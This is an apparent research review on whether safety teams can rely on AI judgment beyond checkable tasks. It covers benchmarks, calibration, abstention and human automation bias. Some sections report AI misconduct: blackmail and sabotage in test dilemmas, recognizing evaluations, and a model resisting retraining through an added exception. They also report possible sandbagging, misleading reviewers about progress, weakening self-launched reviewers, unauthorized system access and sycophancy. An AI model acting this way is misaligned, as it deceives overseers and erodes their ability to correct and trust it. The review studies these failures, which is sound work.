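GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the same two models in the opposite order. It has 206 tasks in 11 valuable fields, including finance, biology, software and alignment. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but calls it bad at software engineering. So the models are level on one broad measure, Fable 5.2 is well ahead on another, and GPT-6.2 Astra is ahead on a third. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI" (artificial general intelligence),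 where "jagged" refers to this unevenness (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). It can hurt people who don't notice it, like the consultants in one field experiment who did worse with an AI's help on a task beyond its ability.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects in areas like architecture, video and data analysis. Evaluators compare each result with the one a paid professional delivered, and the main score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November 2026, reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and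 GPT-6 Astra.

These results fit a single general factor better than Epoch AI's do. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first on the capabilities index in October, and they are level here too. Fable 5.2 was five points above GPT-6 Astra on the index. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, a five-point lead would raise a score from 21% to 43%, close to what Fable 5.2 scored.

Still, the best model fell short of the professional on most projects, while similar models were settling famous problems in mathematics. A client who inferred from the mathematics that the AI would do better than a hired architect would have been wrong, and Premise 2 would have failed. Some of the shortfall may come from trouble handling video and design files rather than from poor judgment. If so, it is weaker evidence about how well the AI would do on a question it can answer in text.

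METR's findings on trends are more encouraging. Its November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*, finds that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR also finds that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and on open-ended tasks.

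AI can improve at every kind of work while the gap between its success on checkable and open-ended tasks grows. If success rose from 60% to 95% on checkable tasks and from 20% to 35% on open-ended ones, the gap would grow from 40 points to 60. An overseer who noticed only the improvement could trust the AI more on open-ended questions than its 35% success rate justified. The danger is greatest when the same system gives both kinds of answer, because the overseer sees it keep improving on checkable tasks.

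### AI forecasters

Forecasting is a useful test of premise 2 because it takes judgment about many subjects and the answers eventually become known. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) releases 1,000 questions every two weeks about events that have not happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers. Some questions come from prediction markets. Others, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%, come from regularly updated data.

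In the first round, superforecasters clearly beat the best model on a sample of 200 questions. Models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet only roughly matched the median answer from members of the public. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) then tested 12 models on 464 Metaculus questions. The best, OpenAI's o3, had a Brier score of 0.135. Older models had often scored no better than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, but o3 was still significantly worse than the site's expert forecasters.

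The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, has since reported that AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on it. This supports premise 2 because models caught up with the best human generalists at a task with slow feedback and no formal proofs, over roughly the same two years in which they became much better at mathematics. But the two improvements may have had separate causes, since a company can train a model directly on old forecasting questions.

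Parity on average can hide large differences between subjects. In Lu's tests, o3-pro scored 0.166 on politics but 0.282 on economics, worse than answering 50% to every question. The closely related o3 scored 0.135 on the same economic questions. Lu suspects that models do worse with numbers and with questions that divide one quantity into several ranges. Wording also affected accuracy, as o3's overall score worsened to 0.199 when Lu asked for the forecast as a fictional conversation between two famous forecasters.

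ForecastBench is also easier than the safety team's problem in several ways. Its data questions come with historical records, so a model can look up how often protests in Niger rose by 10% in the past. It scores answers to unresolved market questions against a human crowd's current forecast, so a model that agrees with the crowd's forecast will look accurate. Its questions cover periods from a week to ten years, but the benchmark began in 2024, so none of the forecasts for three years or longer can have come due.

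Superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament expected far too little AI progress, so matching superforecasters may not show much skill on questions about AI. An AI with the same tendency would underestimate how much a model can change in a year. That error would matter for the company's decision, since the training change it is considering is meant to change the model.

### Whether practice on checkable tasks improves the rest

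If training on problems with automatically checked answers teaches an AI general habits, such as looking for a counterexample before accepting a claim, it should also help the AI with questions that no program can score.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 open models that had received extra training in reasoning. Most of the models that had improved at mathematics had not improved much in other areas. The researchers then trained one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone by two methods. The versions trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, also improved in other subjects, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often lost general abilities. An overseer who sees only a model's mathematics score therefore can't tell whether it has improved more broadly.

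How well ability carries over also depends on the domain it is carried to. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), by Cheng, Hao and colleagues, covers six kinds of task. Models improved at mathematics, code and science even when the training came from another domain, but logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables needed training of their own. The researchers link this to how often each kind of material appears in the text that models first learn from. If they are right, reinforcement learning works partly by helping a model use what it has already read. Training in other domains may therefore help less with questions such as how honest models turn out to be after a year of work, since far less has been written about that than about number theory.

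Both studies used models that are small and old by late 2026 standards, so larger ones may transfer more. The researchers also needed answers to score the results, so they could only measure transfer from checkable tasks to other checkable tasks, and newer models won't remove that limitation. As Bowkis and colleagues point out, nobody can directly measure how far ability extends to tasks that nobody can check.

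Practice with a verifier may teach habits that work badly without one. A model trying to prove a theorem can attempt a hundred approaches and keep the one that passes, because the checker rejects the bad ones. When the model makes a forecast, it has to reject its own bad ideas. Epoch AI's graders found models relying on their first attempts in research that also requires this.

A company could give its AI more relevant practice by rewarding it for predicting how a training change will affect next month's honesty scores. The results would come quickly enough to learn from. But the AI would be learning to predict scores on short tests, and those scores may be a poor guide to honesty over a year of real work.

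## Whether the AI will answer honestly and say what it does not know

Suppose the AI tells the safety team that the training change is harmless, the company goes ahead, and a year later the new model is misleading its users. The team would know that the forecast was wrong, but would still have to find out why.

People have written very little about how well models stay honest over a year of work, so the AI may have been unable to answer and its forecast may have been a guess. In that case, premise 2 was false, because the AI's ability did not carry over to this question.

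The AI may have been able to spot a problem in its new training data but not used that ability. For example, the data may have rewarded vague answers to awkward questions. The AI would have noticed this if it had read the examples one by one, but it read only a summary.

Or the AI may have noticed the vague answers and called the change harmless anyway, perhaps because its developers rewarded agreeable answers in the past or because it is pursuing an aim of its own. Premise 3 assumes that the AI is neither careless nor deceptive, so either fault would make the premise false.

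The team would read the same sentence in every case, but the remedies differ. Clearer instructions and more time help if the AI didn't look. They don't help if it can't tell, and they may only make the report more convincing if it is misleading the team. The team could learn more by giving a fresh copy of the AI the same files and asking for the strongest evidence that the change is harmful. If the copy finds the vague answers, inability wasn't the problem. If it finds nothing, the team learns much less, because the copy may be unable to find the problem or unwilling to report it.

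Even with full records, it can be hard to establish why an AI did something. Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, describes asking Claude Opus 5.5 to write training documents that would make a model accept correction even in extreme cases. Claude added an unrequested exception that lets a model decline to carry out a change it finds abhorrent. The trained model never consented to objectionable retraining, though the same technique worked for the other beliefs. When questioned, Claude acknowledged adding the clause, found no recorded reason for it, and guessed that it had copied a common formula. Lundqvist considers this "highly anecdotal" evidence that Claude underperforms on tasks it dislikes, but careless copying would have ruined the experiment in the same way.

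An AI could also talk itself into a convenient conclusion and report it sincerely. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests, and attributes them partly to "motivated reasoning".

### How researchers measure calibration

An AI that can't answer a question does little harm if it says so. It could do this by attaching a probability to each answer, which is useful if the probabilities are calibrated. Researchers check calibration by grouping answers by stated confidence and comparing each group's confidence with its accuracy.

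The safety team has 40 checked forecasts about the effects of training changes, of which 24 were right. Suppose the AI had stated its confidence in each one:

| Stated confidence | Forecasts | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 7 | 70% | −10 points |
| 80% | 10 | 6 | 60% | +20 points |
| 95% | 20 | 11 | 55% | +40 points |

The AI's average confidence is 82.5% and its accuracy is 60%, so it is overconfident by 22.5 points. A second measure, expected calibration error, takes the size of each gap, ignores its sign, and weights it by the group's share of the answers:

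> 0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 27.5 points

This is higher because underconfidence in the first group no longer offsets overconfidence in the others. The groups are too small to show that the AI's confident forecasts are worse than its hesitant ones, but 11 correct out of 20 is far too few for forecasts made with 95% confidence.

Like a human forecaster, the AI should be both well calibrated and more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

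### Confidence on hard and unfamiliar questions

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. Most models were underconfident on easy science and reading questions and overconfident on hard logic problems.

The researchers gave models a person's sex and current age and asked them to guess the age at which the person would die. The models also had to say how likely the guess was to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, so that the difficulty varied while the subject stayed the same. US life tables supply the correct probabilities. For the 1-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%.

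People also become more overconfident as questions get harder, perhaps because difficulty reduces accuracy more than confidence. If so, that would be a problem for an overseer, because an AI that becomes less accurate in a new domain may sound almost as sure as before.

Models that reason at length before answering were much better calibrated on the life-expectancy questions. Their confidence averaged 53.5% and their score 54.2%, compared with 66.5% and 52.8% for the other models. But this may reflect knowledge of mortality as well as good judgment about uncertainty, since life tables are public and much discussed, and no equivalent table exists for the honesty of AI models.

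Other studies find that accurate models can estimate their own accuracy poorly. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant (2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, some of them unknowable. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103. Random guessing with honestly stated odds would score 0.1875. Several models did worse than that despite reasonable accuracy, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. On scientific questions, *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found no correlation between stated confidence and accuracy in models trained mainly to follow instructions, which gave high confidence by default. Reasoning models did slightly better.

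The safety team wants to know whether the AI can predict its own success. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that every model they tested overestimated its chances of success, though most could tell better than chance which tasks they would pass. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling which tasks they would pass, except among Claude models. The models made roughly rational decisions given their estimates, so their bad decisions came from overestimating their chances. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through long tasks.

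A model can still be overconfident after it finishes the work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini model that had completed its tasks estimated its success rate at 77%, when the actual rate was 22%. Adversarial prompting reduced the overconfidence but did not remove it.

Developers can train calibration directly, but the improvement may not carry over to a new domain. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) examined add-ons that estimate whether a model's answer is right, including probes, which read the model's internal activity. These add-ons improved calibration on the kind of question they were trained on, but not consistently on code and factual questions. Training the model itself to state its confidence worked better. Much of this evidence comes from small or superseded models, and today's best models may well be better calibrated. The team would still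 have to measure their calibration, since higher accuracy does not guarantee better calibration.

### Why models guess when they should decline

*AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 leading models on 263 pairs of tasks, where the right response was to act in one version and abstain in the other. On average, models were 21 percentage points better at acting than at abstaining. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 90.5% of the "act" versions right but only 65.4% of the "abstain" versions. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that abstained more reliably than it acted (79.0% versus 76.5%). The best model handled both versions correctly in only 59.5% of pairs. Models were no more careful when a task involved changing something than when it only involved giving information.

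In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace much of the problem to how people grade models. They asked one model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure of an answer can therefore expect 0.3 points from guessing and 0 from admitting ignorance. Guessing never scores worse, however unsure the model is, so training a model to do well on such tests teaches it to guess when it doesn't know the answer. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave only partial credit.

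Their proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then pays only if the model's chance of being right is above t. If the company needs to be 95% sure, a wrong answer costs 19 points. An AI that is 74% sure can expect

> 0.74 × 1 − 0.26 × 19 = −4.2 points

from answering, so it does better to say that it doesn't know.

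This grading still needs known correct answers, so for year-long honesty forecasts the team would be relying on the AI to admit ignorance out of a habit it had learned in other domains.

### Whether good conduct carries over to new situations

The AI's record of honesty on proofs and programs is less reassuring than it looks, because checking would usually expose a false report there. How it behaves when nobody can detect a false report depends on how far its alignment training generalizes.

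*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which an AI could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The model misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15%. Training it on examples that also showed the AI reasoning about its ethics reduced the rate to 3%, and using nearly three times as many of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

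But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits of other situations. Kutasov and colleagues call the method risky because it hides a problem from the test without doing much to solve it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

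A different kind of training carried over better. The researchers wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. Training on these conversations worked as well on the original test with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and the resulting model had the best overall score on the audit. The results depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the misbehavior rate was 19%.

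Training models on documents that promote good conduct has had mixed results. Kutasov and colleagues used documents about the constitution and stories of admirable AIs, which cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that, for the model it tested, documents about aligned AIs and documents about misaligned ones led to similar scores on realistic chat and agent tests. The two studies used different models and documents, so their results don't contradict each other, but a team can't assume that such training will work on its own AI. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

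It is also hard to tell whether a model that behaves well in tests will behave well outside them. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda recalls that Claude Sonnet 4.5 got an apparently perfect score of 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests, but had recognized that it was being tested. A model's written reasoning may not reveal this. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text, and trained it by having a second model reconstruct the activity from the text alone. The tool revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 took a situation to be a test without writing that it did. Tools like this could help a team tell whether a model doesn't know something or is concealing it, though nothing in the training directly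 rewards faithful translations. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which increases the need for such tools.

These experiments mostly measured whether a model would do something plainly wrong. None of them settles whether an AI that refuses to blackmail an engineer will also admit that it can't forecast honesty.

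### Flattery and answers written for approval

An AI can mislead people without planning to, if training has taught it to give answers they like. Researchers call this sycophancy. Developers often have people compare answers, then train the AI to produce the kind these raters prefer. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews research finding that raters prefer answers that agree with them. They also often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that a plausible made-up answer can therefore earn more reward than admitting ignorance.

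Anthropic lists sycophancy among the failures that existing benchmarks and auditing tools can measure. The team can test for it without knowing the right answer by asking about the training change twice, once as a manager who hopes to go ahead and once as a critic who hopes to stop it. If the AI's forecast changes to match what each asker hopes for, the team should disregard it. If it stays the same, the AI may still be guessing what the company wants, since companies seldom ask about changes they don't want to make.

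Approval is a worse guide when graders can't check the work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AIs whose reports persuaded AI reviewers that their work had accomplished something when it hadn't. This occasionally happened even when the reviewer was told to look for that exact kind of cheating. AIs that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that made the reviews much less critical. Reviewers' ratings could correlate surprisingly poorly with real progress, partly because runs that cheated and overstated their work got less done. These are observations from practice, so they don't show how common the problem is, but they show that adding a reviewer doesn't always help.

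### Why being convinced is weak evidence

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that the team could protect itself by questioning the AI until the team is satisfied. The paper reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

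The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points relative to the control group, and AI moved them 4.6 points further. When 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them, AI still moved opinions 4.1 points more than they did. In a separate experiment on donations to Save the Children, people could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

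The AI's advantage seems to have come from saying more. It averaged 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims.

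Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion and with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

A safety team differs from these participants. It knows its subject, and AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0). The team also has longer than the 14 minutes participants typically had, and its AI may not be trying to persuade it of anything. AI's effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers surveyed again 5 to 10 months later, though a company that decides this month would act while the effect was still strong.

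Being convinced by the AI is evidence that it is right only to the extent that it convinces people more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose the team is 70% sure at first that the change is harmless. If the AI would convince the team 90% of the time when the change is harmless and 85% of the time when it isn't, being convinced should raise the team's confidence only to 71%. If checking the argument cut the 85% to 45%, being convinced would justify 82% confidence. Checking a few of the AI's claims helps the team more than listening to more of them.

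### Whether the AI could mark the edge of its own competence

A defender of premise 3 could reply that the overseer doesn't need to identify where the demonstrated domain ends if the AI can do so. A well-calibrated AI would report 95% confidence on a routine theorem and 55% on the honesty forecast, and the team would defer only when the AI's confidence was high.

Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that a model's internal activity contains signals of whether its answer is right, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* describes larger models as reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. An AI may therefore have usable information about its own limits even when its stated confidence is unreliable.

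How much the team would gain depends on how many of its guesses the AI flags. Suppose the AI knows enough to answer 60% of the questions in a new domain and gets 95% of those right. It guesses at the rest and gets half right, so it is 77% accurate overall. If it flags four fifths of its guesses and a tenth of the answers it knows, its unflagged answers are 89% accurate. If it flags only a fifth of its guesses and still flags a tenth of the answers it knows, its unflagged answers are 78% accurate, one point better than with no flags. Both figures are too low for a company that needs 95% accuracy.

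Before relying on the AI's confidence, the team would need evidence that it stays accurate in subjects where the AI had no calibration training. Developers could leave several subjects out of that training, including some where feedback is slow, and then test the AI on them, with some questions that nobody could answer. The AI's confidence would have to fall when its accuracy falls and, within each subject, be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. It should also stay the same when the asker hopes for a particular answer, or when the AI has reason to think that nobody will check.

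If the AI passed all these tests, the team would have reason to give more weight to its confidence about the training change, though it would still be untested on the honesty forecast itself. The team can take the AI's doubts seriously even before running these tests. Training tends to reward confident answers, so "I don't know" is often more informative than "I'm sure". This doesn't hold if the AI wants to block the change, because professing doubt might be the easiest way to do so.

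## How people rely on machines that are usually right

Overseers who defer only where the premises hold must accept an AI's answers inside its demonstrated domain and not defer to it elsewhere, often within the same day. Psychologists have studied for decades whether people can do this with autopilots, alarms and diagnostic software. People mostly do it badly, although a good machine often still improves their average results.

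Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's wrong advice despite available evidence against it. Suppose the safety team's AI lists four risks in the training change and leaves out the one that matters. If the team checks only those four, it makes an error of omission. If the AI instead calls the change harmless and the team goes ahead despite worrying results in its own test logs, the team makes an error of commission.

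### A flight simulator with an imperfect assistant

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that she, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They had to follow a moving target with a joystick and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

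Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong directions on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. The aided students also followed an average of 65% of the wrong directions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six, though their gauges and map showed that the directions were wrong.

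They did this even though they underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. So an overseer who says "I know it makes mistakes" may still rely on it too much. Students who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

Even so, the aided students gave more correct responses overall (88.7 against 83.7), because the aid was right on 88 events and its help there outweighed the harm on the other 12. On these figures, the aid would have done more harm than good if it had failed about twice as often and the students had relied on it just as much. The same could happen to a safety team in a new domain, where the AI's error rate can rise while the team keeps relying on it as much as before.

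### How a good record reduces checking

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey explain both kinds of error mainly in terms of attention. People who monitor a machine usually have other work to do, and that work competes with the monitoring for their attention.

At first, an overseer checks most answers. Nearly every check confirms the answer, so checking seems pointless, and the overseer checks fewer answers, less carefully. The overseer then catches fewer of the machine's mistakes, so the machine looks more reliable than it is, which seems to justify checking even less. When the machine fails, the overseer either isn't looking or looks at the right information without taking it in.

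Much of this reliance is sensible. If a check takes 20 minutes and a missed mistake takes ten hours to repair, checking saves time only when the chance of a mistake is above one in 30. A team whose AI gets one answer in 100 wrong should stop checking most of them. But those checks are also how the team would find out if the AI started getting one answer in three wrong.

Parasuraman and Manzey found these problems in experts as well as novices, and found that practice alone did not remove them. People who practice with a reliable machine mostly see it being right. Expertise helps them recognize a mistake, but only if they look for it. In experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey review, people noticed far fewer failures when a machine's reliability stayed constant than when it varied.

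The conclusion that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias is slightly too strong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested 48 people working alone and 48 pairs in a simulator. Teaching some participants about automation bias and the errors it causes reduced errors of commission (following wrong automated advice) but not errors of omission (missing problems the automation didn't flag). Pairs made both errors as often as people working alone, so a safety team can't assume that a second reader will catch what the first one misses.

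### Checking one answer in ten

Suppose the team checks one answer in ten, chosen at random, and a check always reveals a mistake if there is one. The AI is almost never wrong on the usual questions. Then, without anyone noticing, the questions change to a kind on which it is wrong 30% of the time. Each new answer has a 3% chance of being both wrong and checked (0.1 × 0.3), so the chance that the team has caught at least one mistake after n answers is

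> 1 − 0.97ⁿ

The table compares this with other rates of checking.

| Share of answers checked | Mistake caught within 10 answers | Within 100 answers | Answers needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 97% | almost 100% | 9 |
| One in 10 | 26% | 95% | 99 |
| One in 50 | 6% | 45% | 498 |

A team that checks one in ten answers will have received about 30 wrong ones by the time it can be 95% sure of having caught a mistake. If people overlook half the mistakes in the answers they check, the team must check 199 answers instead of 99 to be that sure. It may also dismiss the first mistake it catches as one of the AI's rare slips.

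The same ten checks would help much more if the team used them on the first ten answers of the new kind, because it would probably learn about the problem after three wrong answers instead of 30. This only works if someone notices that the questions have changed. If the first new question is the honesty forecast, even checking every answer wouldn't help in time, because nobody can check that one for a year.

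### Radiologists and consultants in 2023

Two experiments from 2023 showed that professionals have the same difficulty with AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories that determine what care a patient needs next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

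| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that the very experienced group had only five members, averaging more than 15 years of experience. Experience helped, but even this group was wrong more than half the time when the AI was wrong.

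The inexperienced readers also rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions. If these rates held throughout the last 40 mammograms, these readers got about 62% right, whereas copying the AI every time would have given them 70%. The very experienced readers got about 71%. Neither group was good at telling which suggestions to accept.

The second experiment is closer to the safety team's problem because the researchers deliberately gave people a task outside the AI's range. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, gave tasks to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. On 18 tasks that suited the model, such as developing ideas for a new product, consultants who used it completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced better work. The researchers designed one more task so that the model would get it wrong.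 Consultants had to advise a company using a spreadsheet and some interviews, and the interviews contained details that changed the meaning of the figures.

About 84% of the consultants working without AI solved that case, compared with 70% of those with AI and 60% of those who had also received a short training in how to use it. Graders rated the AI users' recommendations as better written and argued, even when the recommendations were wrong. The consultants struggled because an answer from beyond the model's range looked just like one from within it. A current model might well solve this particular case, but a better model doesn't remove that difficulty.

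### Trials with newer systems

The mammography result has held up with a commercial AI product and a better comparison. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 cases without AI, then the same cases with it six weeks later. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. With AI, they also looked at fewer points per second in those images.

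The 14 false alarms had the opposite effect. Readers correctly cleared 39% of those healthy patients with the AI's help, up from 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram in which six of ten readers saw something suspicious when they worked alone, but only two did after the AI had marked three areas. Readers can examine a marked area and reject the AI's suggestion, but they get no such prompt to check an area it left unmarked. For the safety team, "no problems found" may therefore be more dangerous than a false warning.

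Both experiments contained far more AI mistakes than would occur in a clinic. At the error rates found in practice, the net effect of AI help can be good. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) reports that AI made radiologists more accurate at detecting breast cancer in one study. This is consistent with the simulator experiment, where the aid caused new errors but still raised the total score.

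Language models explain their suggestions, and a good explanation makes people more likely to accept both correct and wrong ones. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports a 2026 study by Song and colleagues, in which ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases with help from GPT-5 or the older GPT-4o. When the model gave a better rationale, readers rejected fewer correct suggestions, but their odds of accepting a wrong one rose by 71%. Greater expertise cut those odds by 46%. If a reader had a 40% chance of accepting a wrong suggestion, a better rationale would raise it to about 53%, while greater expertise would lower it to about 26%. In one case, one of the models named the wrong tumor and justified it well, and four of five readers agreed.

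How much these results apply to a safety team depends partly on how much the team cares about the outcome. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, such as judging whether a stranger would reoffend. Where experts did a task from their own jobs, the evidence for bias was much weaker or absent. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to review the AI's advice properly. A lack of incentive can't be the whole explanation, because the screening readers were experts at their usual task, although no patient's care depended on their decisions in the experiment.

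Effort also affects how well people check a machine's work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested labels. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work, and when they viewed AI more favorably. A safety team has a strong incentive to get the honesty forecast right, but checking it would take about as much work as any check could.

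*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people say they don't know less often after receiving AI advice, even when the advice is wrong and they earn money for accuracy. The advice could therefore leave the team worse off than no advice would, because someone who would have admitted not knowing gives a wrong answer instead.

### Ignoring a better machine

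People also rely too little on machines that are usually right. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to make forecasts, such as how well students would do in a business degree, and to choose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. Participants who had first seen the model's forecasts and errors were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even when they had seen it do better than they did. People lost confidence faster in the model than in a human who made the same mistake.

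In a later paper, the same three researchers found that people became more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Allowing small adjustments is an easy way to get people to use a good model, but it might also make overseers comfortable with a bad one, because they would feel in control without correcting much.

Whether people avoid a machine or rely on it too much may depend on whether they see its mistakes. If so, a safety team could trust an AI less in domains where it can check the AI's work than in domains where it can't. Mistakes the team sees in the first kind of domain might make it wary, but it would see none in the AI's year-long honesty forecasts, because it has no results to compare them with.

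Doctors have lost accuracy by giving a model's answers too little weight. In a 2024 randomized trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through difficult cases. The median diagnostic score was 76% for those who could consult GPT-4 and 74% for those who couldn't. GPT-4 alone scored about 92%.

A team that responds to automation bias by telling its members to be sceptical of everything would reject good answers inside the AI's demonstrated domain, where the case for deferring is strongest.

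### When the pair beats the better partner

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The combination usually did better than people alone, but on average it did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

The effect of combining people with AI depended most on which was better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination performed 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone, but when the AI outperformed people, it performed 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Combining them led to losses in decision tasks and showed signs of gains in content creation, though only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks.

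| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

The AI was as accurate at identifying birds as it was at spotting fake reviews. People who know birds can often tell when the AI has misidentified one, so they correct its errors and keep the rest of its answers. But people who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for deciding when to overrule the AI, and some of their corrections introduce mistakes.

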